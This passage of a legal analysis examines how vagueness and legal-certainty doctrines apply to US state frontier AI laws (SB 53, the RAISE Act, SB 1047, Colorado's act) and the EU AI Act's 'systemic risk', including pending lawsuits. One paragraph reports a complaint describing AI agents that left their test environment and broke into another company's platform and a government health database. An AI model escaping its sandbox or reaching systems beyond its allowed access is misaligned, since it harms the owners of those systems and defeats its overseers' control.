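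If Congress passed a law about "catastrophic risk" and the Commerce Department interpreted the phrase, a court could therefore reject even a reasonable interpretation in favor of one it preferred. A company that had relied on the department's interpretation might later learn that the court read the law differently.

But the Court left Congress a way to avoid this. A statute can expressly authorize an agency to define a term, or give it discretion through a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Congress should therefore state plainly in the federal AI bills that the regulator may define the trigger. If it leaves the trigger vague without saying this, a judge may decide what it means instead of the regulator.

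*Loper Bright* concerned how courts interpret laws, and judges have usually given agencies more leeway on facts. Whether a filter blocks 97% of questions is a factual matter, and so is most of the dispute over whether a model can help a novice. Anthropic's draft would remove the leeway on facts too, a much larger change than *Loper Bright* made.

The decision interpreted a federal statute, so it does not control how state courts read state laws. In *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the California Supreme Court said that if the legislature has given an agency power to make law on a subject, courts ask little more than whether a regulation is within that power and reasonably necessary. If the agency is only interpreting a statute, courts decide for themselves what the statute means, and give the agency's view more weight if the agency has relevant expertise and has been careful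 and consistent.

Under SB 53, almost everything an agency could publish about "catastrophic risk" would be interpretation. A careful, long-standing explanation from the Office of Emergency Services might persuade a judge, but a reading that the attorney general first put forward in a lawsuit would probably count for much less.

New York's courts defer to an agency's reading of a statute when the question calls for the agency's special knowledge, but not when it is purely about what the legislature meant. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980), the state's highest court treated a dispute over a cap on insurance payments for lost wages as the second kind of question and rejected the insurance superintendent's reading. The superintendent's department later became part of the Department of Financial Services, which now includes DIGIT.

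Under that test, courts would defer to DIGIT's rules on some RAISE Act terms more than others. A court would probably respect a sensible rule on whether a model's help with a pathogen is "expert-level", because that depends on technical knowledge. Whether "serious injury" includes psychological harm looks more like a question about what the legislature intended. The power to make rules helps the office in both cases, but a developer could rely more confidently on a rule about expert-level help than on one about psychological harm.

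## Vagueness claims against AI laws in US courts

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Companies have brought vagueness claims against other laws on AI and online services, two of which use wording close to the disputed terms. A 2024 Colorado law requires "reasonable care" from AI developers, and a California law on children's online safety forbids what is "materially detrimental". The most important ruling so far, on the children's safety law, went against California.

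### "Materially detrimental" in California's children's code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covers online services that children are likely to use and is not specific to AI. It forbids businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The same words appear in its ban on "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate users' choices. Other clauses allow certain uses of data only if the business can show a compelling reason why they serve "the best interests of children".

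NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept these provisions blocked while the case continues because it found that NetChoice was likely to prove them unconstitutionally vague.

California had argued that "materially detrimental" meant causing meaningful harm. Its examples included using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges called these extreme cases and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, but the act gave no guidance on those. The act also counted harm to any single child. Suppose an app has 2 million child users, and one in 1,000 of them loses some sleep because of its late-night alerts. The maximum penalty for a negligent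 violation is $2,500 per affected child, so the company owes up to $5 million if lost sleep is "material" and nothing if it isn't.

The requirement that a business have "reason to know" of the harm did not save the provisions. A state-of-mind requirement can make a law fairer, but these provisions did not make clear what counted as harm.

The ruling matters for the AI laws partly because the Ninth Circuit blocked the provisions even though it accepted that some uses of data would plainly be harmful and the penalties were only civil. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a few clear cases are normally enough to save a civil law that regulates business. The court cited the stricter standard for laws that affect speech, but it never decided that these provisions restrict speech. A company suing over SB 53 in a federal court in California could argue that a few obvious violations are no longer enough to save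 a vague clause. Federal courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow the decision.

The AI laws are less vulnerable to the objection that troubled the judges most. In the children's code, "materially" described the size of the harm, which could be anything from sleep loss to sexual exploitation. SB 53 counts a harm only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys, damages or takes property worth above $1 billion, and it uses "materially" for the model's contribution to that harm. A developer can't be sure how large that contribution must be, but it does know that minor harms don't count.

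### "Reasonable care" in Colorado

The Colorado case is the most direct test of "reasonable care", a term that SB 1047 also used. Colorado's law covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those that are a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education or health care. Their developers must use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of characteristics such as race or age.

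xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) lists "reasonable care", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" among the terms xAI calls vague. The company argues that developers cannot tell what they must do and that the attorney general has almost unlimited discretion. In the words of its complaint, which Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* quotes, the "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement".

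*NetChoice* gives xAI a new argument about "reasonable care". California had defended the phrase "best interests of children" by pointing out that family courts use it to decide custody. The Ninth Circuit replied that a family court applies it to one child, with detailed facts, whereas a website would have to apply it in advance to every child. xAI could similarly argue that a jury in a negligence case applies "reasonable care" to one past accident, whereas an AI developer would have to apply it in advance. This argument is weaker than the one about children, because negligence law has long required manufacturers to decide in advance what is careful for thousands of unknown buyers, as carmakers do when they design brakes.

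Developers covered by Colorado's law can also refer to a federal guideline from 1978, which treated a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of discrimination. If a hiring program accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below that threshold. The guideline doesn't settle what care a developer must take, but it gives the developer something to measure. No comparable benchmark exists for a model's contribution to a biological attack, so a law like SB 1047 might fail a vagueness challenge even if Colorado's law survives one.

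The court has not ruled on any of this in the orders reported so far. On April 27 it granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement, according to HR Dive. The order gave xAI 28 days to file a new motion or an amended complaint once Colorado adopted either final rules or a replacement law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that both Governor Jared Polis and Weiser had expressed reservations about the original law. Polis had already released a draft replacement, under which developers would be responsible for discriminatory results when a customer used their product as designed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). If the state abandons "reasonable care", the court may never decide whether the phrase was clear enough.

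### Training data and deepfakes

xAI had already sued California on December 29, 2025 over Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they train on. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three claims: that the law forces the company to speak, that it takes property without compensation, and that it is vague.

The phrase "high-level summary" is an obvious target for a vagueness claim because it does not specify how detailed the summary must be. A developer that trains on 40,000 datasets might group them into "web pages", "books" and "licensed news", or it might describe each one. But the statute also lists topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. With that list, the only doubt is how much a developer must write on each topic.

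On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found that xAI had standing to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but that its property claim was too abstract. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). A preliminary injunction normally requires more than a possibility, so xAI could still win the case after losing this motion.

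xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was pending in July. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lists commercial speech and the First Amendment among the key issues on appeal, and does not list vagueness. That emphasis makes sense. A company that is unsure how much to disclose can protect itself by disclosing more, although it may give away trade secrets. A company that is unsure whether it may release a model has no similarly cheap way to be safe.

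In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who had posted an AI-altered parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged two California laws on election deepfakes. One restricted "materially deceptive" content around elections, meaning altered or invented media that a reasonable person would take for a real recording. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck that law down, mainly because it restricted far more political speech than the Constitution allows. The other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether "materially" is too vague, but it illustrates how free-speech claims often matter more than vagueness claims.

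### Why the frontier laws are still untested

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The department joined xAI's Colorado case on April 24, 2026. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

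The department did not take up xAI's vagueness claim. Its complaint argued only that Colorado's law violates equal protection, both by pushing developers to adjust results by race and sex and by exempting systems meant to increase diversity. The department limited itself to this argument because it entered the case under a statute that lets the attorney general join lawsuits about unequal treatment based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. SB 53 and the laws copied from it do not involve such treatment, so the department would need a different theory to challenge them, for example that they conflict with federal law. A developer is the more natural party to claim vagueness, because fair notice is a right of the companies that must obey a law.

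Developers have had little reason to sue so far, because New York's amended act does not take effect until January 2027 and the main duties in Illinois start in 2028. A suit would also be awkward for a developer that has itself warned of catastrophic harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opens a separate case against five AI companies, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors about a "catastrophic AI-related incident". A company that uses such a phrase could still argue that the legal definition is unclear, but it could hardly claim not to know what legislators were worried about.

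### Testing three provisions

SB 53 requires developers to follow the plans they publish. The original RAISE Act would have banned deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. Only the SB 53 duty is law. All three provisions regulate businesses through civil penalties, so courts would start from the lenient version of the vagueness test, but the provisions differ in ways that matter under that test.

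| | SB 53: follow the plan | RAISE Act (June 2025): no unreasonable risk | SB 1047: reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must judge** | Whether it is keeping its own promises | Whether the risk left after all safeguards is too large | Whether it has taken enough precautions |
| **When the state can seek the main penalty** | After a broken promise | After release, even if nobody is hurt | After actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
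| **Where a court could look for meaning** | The company's framework | Negligence and product-safety law | Negligence law and four considerations in the bill |

A company would challenge SB 53's duty to write a plan rather than its duty to follow it. The plan must cover capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and the company might leave out something that the attorney general later thinks it should have included. *NetChoice* offers some support for this challenge. In 2024 the same judges blocked a requirement that companies write reports on whether their services risked "material detriment to children", and in 2026 they recalled having called that requirement "vague and onerous".

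California would answer that the children's code required companies to judge, in their reports, what content was harmful for children to see. SB 53 covers weapons, specified crimes and models that escape control, and its definition includes a numerical threshold for the harm. Most violations would also involve a promise the company wrote itself. A dispute over a broken promise about filters, for example, would not involve the meaning of "catastrophic risk". The vagueness challenge to this provision is the weakest of the three.

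To defend SB 1047's duty of care, the state would rely on the long common-law history of "reasonable care". A developer would answer that this history comes from cases about barges and cars, not AI laboratories. The developer could also cite Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Dimaya* to argue that a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of computing calls for a stricter vagueness test, but no other justice joined that part of his opinion.

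The developer would have a stronger vagueness claim against the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms", but winning it would probably remove little else from the bill. Under the California rule that the Ninth Circuit applied in *NetChoice*, a court can cut out an invalid provision if the rest still reads properly, still works, and would have been passed by the legislature on its own. The catch-all was a separate item at the end of a list, and legislators worried about biological weapons would probably have passed the bill without it.

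Suppose a developer's evaluators estimate the chance that a model will help cause 100 deaths in its first year, and their estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The developer installs every safeguard it can find and releases the model. The model proves very useful in medical research, and nobody is hurt. A year later, the attorney general sues for $10 million under the RAISE Act's ban, claiming that the risk was unreasonable on the day of release.

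The developer would have a serious vagueness argument. The bill did not specify a probability or whether the medical benefits counted. Two judges could therefore disagree about what to measure, as judges did over sugar prices before *Cohen Grocery*. The developer would also have to make a single forecast about millions of strangers, which is close to what troubled the court about the children's code.

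New York would reply that the bill defined the harm narrowly and that, unlike in *Johnson*, a court would judge real conduct. It could also propose limiting the bill by reading "unreasonable risk" as in product-safety law, which weighs benefits as well as dangers. A federal court would have to consider that reading.

This is the strongest challenge of the three, because the penalty did not depend on any injury and the bill specified neither an acceptable level of risk nor what to weigh against that risk. It would work best as an as-applied challenge by a company like the one in the example. Striking down the whole ban would be much harder. If another developer's tests had shown a model guiding novices through every step of making a nerve agent, and the developer had released it without safeguards, that company would struggle to argue that it had to guess whether the ban applied.

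Legislators could have weakened even the as-applied challenge by adding one sentence requiring courts to weigh a model's benefits against its risk, and to judge that risk by what the developer knew or should have known at release. The developer would then know what to compare, though still not whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is too high.

### Is releasing a model speech?

Courts apply a stricter vagueness test to laws that restrict speech, so a developer challenging a ban on releasing a model would try to show that the model is a form of expression. xAI makes a version of this argument in its lawsuit against Colorado. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI calls developing a model an "expressive act" and objects that the law would force it to change Grok's training data and instructions to suit the state's views.

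A developer has two ways to argue that an AI law restricts speech. The first is that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, are computer code, which some courts have treated as speech since the 1990s. The second is that the model's answers are speech, so a state that bans a model for giving certain answers is censoring them.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, reject both versions of the free-speech claim against laws like SB 1047. Unlike ordinary source code, which programmers write and can read, a model's weights come from an automated training process, and experts can interpret only parts of them with great effort. Publishing the weights therefore does not communicate a message in the usual sense. The model's answers are not the developer's message either, since a chatbot can describe a beetle's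 mating habits even if its developers know nothing about them.

On this view, a model is more like a tool for producing speech. The First Amendment protects such tools, but less strongly than speech itself. To regulate them, a state normally needs an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass casualties easily qualifies as an important aim. Salib and colleagues compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

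Their argument is persuasive about weapons, but it leaves developers some room to object. Companies deliberately choose many of a model's attitudes through training and written instructions. If Colorado told xAI what Grok should say about fairness, the state would be interfering with something much closer to an opinion. Salib and colleagues accept that a law could go too far in this way, for example by banning AI systems that criticize the government.

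Users may also have a right to receive a model's answers, whoever or whatever produced them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. But the judge allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. That right would help a developer whose model is banned entirely because a few of its answers are dangerous.

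The closest precedent for a challenge to New York's original ban is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), from the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court accepted that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A court following *Corley* would probably treat a ban on dangerous models the same way. Vagueness would still matter more in this ban than in an accounting law, because a developer worried about breaking the law might withhold a lawful model, and its users would lose access to a great deal of harmless information.

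Developers who publish their model weights have the strongest free speech argument, because the law would forbid them from publishing something. But the facts would also be least favorable to them, since nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it.

SB 53 raises a different speech question, which doesn't depend on what a model is, because the law makes companies publish frontier AI frameworks and risk summaries that people write. Courts are usually lenient about rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, such as a calorie count. A test score looks like a plain fact, but a company's conclusion that a model poses an acceptable catastrophic risk looks more like an opinion on a disputed subject. The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's training-data case may show how that court will treat such disclosures, although a list of datasets is closer to a plain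 fact than a risk assessment is.

A free-speech challenge to SB 53 as a whole would be easier in one respect than NetChoice's challenge to the entire children's code. NetChoice lost that challenge because it had not shown the court the full range of businesses and activities the code covered. SB 53 covers a small number of developers, so a challenger could describe nearly all of them.

### Asking a judge to stop frontier AI

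While companies argue that new statutes are too vague, several plaintiffs are using older, broader laws to seek much stronger limits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), that request was still pending in November, and OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

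Eight other states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. That order would be at least as hard to follow as a requirement to avoid "unreasonable risk", because people disagree about human values and there is no agreed test for alignment with them.

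The broadest case began on November 12, 2026, when four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits are asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and does not mention AI or catastrophe.

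Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced models that pose "catastrophic risks";
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

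The item about hacking is the easiest to judge, because computer-crime laws already define unauthorized access. The complaint also describes two real incidents, one in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company's platform, and another in which an agent gained access to an Australian government health database. The companies might still argue that they are not responsible for what an agent did without instructions.

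No statute defines the "catastrophic risks" in the third item for this purpose. SB 53 uses its definition to set what developers must plan for and report, and does not make it illegal to create such a risk. The nonprofits therefore also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms the health or property of a whole community. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that the interference caused by a public nuisance must be both substantial and unreasonable. It is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

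This is a cost-benefit test like the Hand formula, but the judge would have to apply it to all of frontier AI, without a stated level of harm. The result would depend almost entirely on which catastrophe the judge has in mind. Suppose the judge accepts a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and values preventing a death at $13 million. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is $130 million a year, which the benefits of AI could easily outweigh. If it would kill a billion people, the expected loss is $130 trillion a year, more than the world produces.

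The executives' statements don't fill this gap. The nonprofits rely on Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That estimate does not specify how many people would be harmed or when, or how much of the risk would remain if only these five companies stopped.

The nonprofits face other obstacles too. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, and the groups say they diverted resources from other work. That may be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023. A California appeals court has been less receptive to nuisance claims against technology companies, refusing to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

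The companies will probably argue that the legislature already chose how to deal with catastrophic risk when it required plans and reports in SB 53 instead of banning models. California's courts do not let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a statute does not permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it, and SB 53 does not expressly permit the release of a dangerous model. The companies may have a stronger argument that the judge should leave such a large question of economic policy to legislators.

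Fair notice is less of a problem in this case than under the RAISE Act's ban, because the nonprofits are asking for an order about future conduct rather than a fine for past releases. The companies would know about the order before anyone could punish them for breaking it. But the order would have to be clear. An order not to develop "superintelligence" would have the same defect as the data-security order in *LabMD*, because the companies and the nonprofits would disagree about when a model qualified.

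A judge could avoid that by forbidding any new training run above 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 53. The companies could follow such an order, and a court could check whether they had. But the order would also stop them from training a safer replacement for a model already in use, unless the judge wrote an exception and defined "safer".

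## Legal certainty in European law and the AI Act's "systemic risk"

Frontier developers that offer their models in Europe must also comply with the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its strictest rules for such models depend on the phrase "systemic risk" and normally apply above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company that finds the phrase too unclear can invoke the European principle of legal certainty, but not the American vagueness doctrine.

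### Clear rules and a clear basis for penalties

Two courts have developed the principle. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on EU law, including the AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries.

Legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects foreseeable. People should be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", as the European Court of Justice (2008) put it in *Intertanko*. Penalties need particular clarity. In *Könecke* (1984), the same court held that even a non-criminal penalty must have a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbid convicting anyone of an act that was not an offence when it was committed. Judges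 read both articles as also requiring legislators to define offences clearly.

The principle of legal certainty is strongest when people cannot find out what the rule is. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. An EU regulation banned certain items from the cabin, but the EU had never published the annex that listed them. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that the annex could not bind passengers.

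Courts are much more tolerant of open wording in a published law. In *Intertanko*, shipping groups challenged a directive that required EU countries to punish polluting the sea through "serious negligence", a term it did not define. The court upheld the directive, reasoning that nobody could list every careless act in advance and that all the member states' legal systems already used the concept of negligence. It defined serious negligence as a patent breach of the duty of care. Each country also had to define the offence when it wrote the directive into its own law.

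This reasoning only partly helps the AI Act. Legislators could not list every systemic risk from AI, just as they could not list every careless act at sea. But "systemic risk" does not have the long history in national law that negligence has. The term came from finance, where EU law uses it for the risk of a disruption to the financial system. The AI Act is also a regulation, which applies directly, so national parliaments will not supply a definition.

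### Professionals are expected to take advice

In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the French definition of a medicine was too imprecise to tell him what he could sell. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, which it defined partly as any substance "presented for treating or preventing disease". A criminal court had fined the manager, Michel Cantoni, 10,000 francs for selling vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, surgical alcohol and mineral supplements at his supermarket in Sens.

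French judges had disagreed about such products. The appeal court in Angers treated mineral supplements as medicines in May 1988 but not in January 1989. The Strasbourg court still ruled unanimously against Cantoni. It accepted that definitions often have a "penumbra of doubt" at the edges, because laws must keep pace with changing circumstances. This doubt is compatible with Article 7 if the law is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases".

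The decisive point for the court was that France's highest court had ruled against sellers like Cantoni in every such case since at least 1957. Cantoni was also a professional, and professionals can be expected to take special care and to get legal advice if necessary. A lawyer could have told him that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

A frontier developer can afford lawyers, but they would have no comparable line of cases on "systemic risk" to read. *Soros v. France* (2011) suggests that the lack of precedent may not be a defence. French courts had convicted the investor George Soros of insider trading for buying shares in a French bank after hearing of a plan to acquire a large stake in it. He argued that the law did not clearly cover someone with no professional connection to the bank. The Strasbourg court ruled against him by four votes to three, reasoning that such an experienced investor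 should have been especially cautious because no French court had decided a similar case. Tamietti, in *Le Principe de Légalité aux Termes de l’Article 7*, thinks the decision could significantly influence EU criminal law, since the Charter protects the same principle.

### How the test differs from the American one

The European test is formally stricter in one respect. An American company challenging a business regulation as a whole normally has to show that it is vague in every application, while *Cantoni* requires clarity in the large majority of cases. A law that is clear in 60 cases out of 100 would survive the American test but might fail the European one. The expectation that professionals take advice reduces this difference, because it lets a court treat a doubtful case as a risk the company chose to run.

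European judges also pay less attention than American judges do to whether a penalty is called civil or criminal. They consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, and in 2011 the Strasbourg court treated a €6 million Italian competition fine as criminal. A large fine under the AI Act would probably count as criminal too. When a company faces a civil penalty in the United States, courts normally test the law for vagueness less strictly, whatever the amount.

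European courts accept official discretion more readily than American courts do, provided that the law sets limits and judges can review the result. In 2008, the EU Court of Justice rejected a chemical company's complaint that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had too open-ended a power to fine cartel members up to 10% of their sales. Judges can also clarify an unclear EU law as they apply it, as they did with "serious negligence", whereas an American federal court cannot rewrite a state law such as SB 53.

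A developer would probably have to wait for the Commission to act before it could argue that a rule violates legal certainty. Companies can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly, but they can appeal against a fine and argue that the rule behind it is invalid. The EU courts could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Such a case would usually depend on the company's own conduct, much like an American as-applied challenge.

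### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and the website AI Act Documents reproduces the definition in its text of Article 55. A risk must meet these conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- The impact comes from the models' reach, or from harm, either actual or "reasonably foreseeable", to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".
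- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the companies that build products on the model, and to their users.

The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. SB 53 covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage above stated thresholds, caused in one of a few listed ways. The European definition could also cover harm to elections or widespread discrimination.

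The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Suppose the best model in January answers 80% of the questions on a difficult virology test, and by December a rival model answers 95%. Under a literal reading of the definition, the January model no longer has high-impact capabilities, although it would help an attacker as much as before.

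The reference to the market is also awkward, because the wording seems to require an effect on the market even when the harm is to public safety. A nerve agent attack might kill 60 people in one city without noticeably affecting trade. EU courts interpret laws in light of their purpose, so they would be unlikely to exclude the attack for that reason. One of the Act's introductory recitals mentions chemical and biological weapons among the risks legislators had in mind.

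A threshold for training compute settles most doubts about which models the strictest rules cover. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The January model in the example would therefore stay within the law. The developer has to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data, its autonomy and its number of users.

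The threshold settles much less about what a developer must do. Article 55, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. In the terms used for the American laws, it requires a developer to lower the probability of harm *p* but sets no threshold *t*.

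The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with yearly sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but a company can be negligent without knowing that it broke the law.

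### What scholars and companies object to

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the concept of "systemic risk" undermines the AI Act's aim of legal certainty. He calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it compares models with whatever the best models can do at the time. The Act also does not specify how the Commission should weigh its criteria for designating smaller models, or whether it must consider all of them.

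A company can count its operations and learn whether the presumption applies, so Carey goes too far when he adds that the computing threshold "provides no certainty". He argues more convincingly that the number doesn't identify which risks the law is meant to prevent. A model trained with less computing could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depended on it, and a larger model might do no harm. He reports that about 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025, while 63 had passed a tenth of it by December 2024.

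His remaining worry is that companies will decide what counts as a systemic risk. They have the expertise, but they may favor risks that engineers can measure. Engineers can test how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but testing for damage to democracy is much harder.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers too little. If a cheap older model can discriminate against job applicants as effectively as the newest one, discrimination is not "specific" to the most advanced models, and it may fall outside the definition however many people it affects. They also point out that finance researchers study how failures spread between institutions, while the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model.

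Hacker and colleagues also survey earlier critics. Griffin objects that the Act combines technical risk, social risk and uncertainty in one concept, which is therefore hard to measure. Palumbo asks how much political discretion legislators have handed over, and to whom. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario make the most telling point for legal certainty: computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers could each identify systemic risks in legitimate but incompatible ways, a problem similar to the one judges faced in the sugar-price cases before *Cohen Grocery*.

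ESM3, a model that designs proteins, shows that even the term "general-purpose" can be unclear. Its developer trained the largest version with about 10^24 operations. Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Act never explains generality, and argues that ESM3 could qualify. If ESM3 does not qualify, a model that raises serious biological risks could escape the systemic-risk rules because it works with proteins instead of human language.

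The companies' objections have been less detailed. In July 2025, more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules, which covers far more than systemic risk. Later that month, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the Act. He did not specify which terms were uncertain, so it is hard to tell whether Meta objected to vagueness or to the duties themselves.

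### How the guidelines and the Code of Practice narrow the terms

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, and eight days later published guidelines on who has to follow the rules, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting more than a thousand participants, including AI companies. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

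The two documents replace some of the Act's open terms with more definite ones.

| Open point in the Act | More definite version | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are "general-purpose" | Guidelines: more than 10^23 operations, and able to generate text or speech, or images or video from text | Unusual models such as ESM3 |
| What "systemic risk" covers | Code: four named risks that every signatory must assess | Which other risks a company must look for |
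| How much risk may remain | Code: acceptance criteria that the company sets and justifies | How strict the criteria must be |
| Reporting "without undue delay" | Code: first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Which incidents are "serious" |

The named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For weapons, the Code's test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for an attacker or significantly increases the harm an attack could do. "Significantly" is no more exact than SB 53's "materially", but developers at least know what to test for.

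Much like SB 53, the Code leaves the company to set the missing threshold *t*. A signatory describes levels of risk in terms of what its model can do, explains which levels it would accept, and allows a safety margin. The Code goes further than SB 53 because a signatory also commits not to proceed with a model unless it judges the risk acceptable. This commitment resembles the ban in the first RAISE Act, except that the company chooses the standard in advance instead of a court supplying it afterwards.

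The guidelines also address a question that California has left open, whether a company such as Airbnb becomes a developer by adapting Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. A company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than a customer-service chatbot would need.

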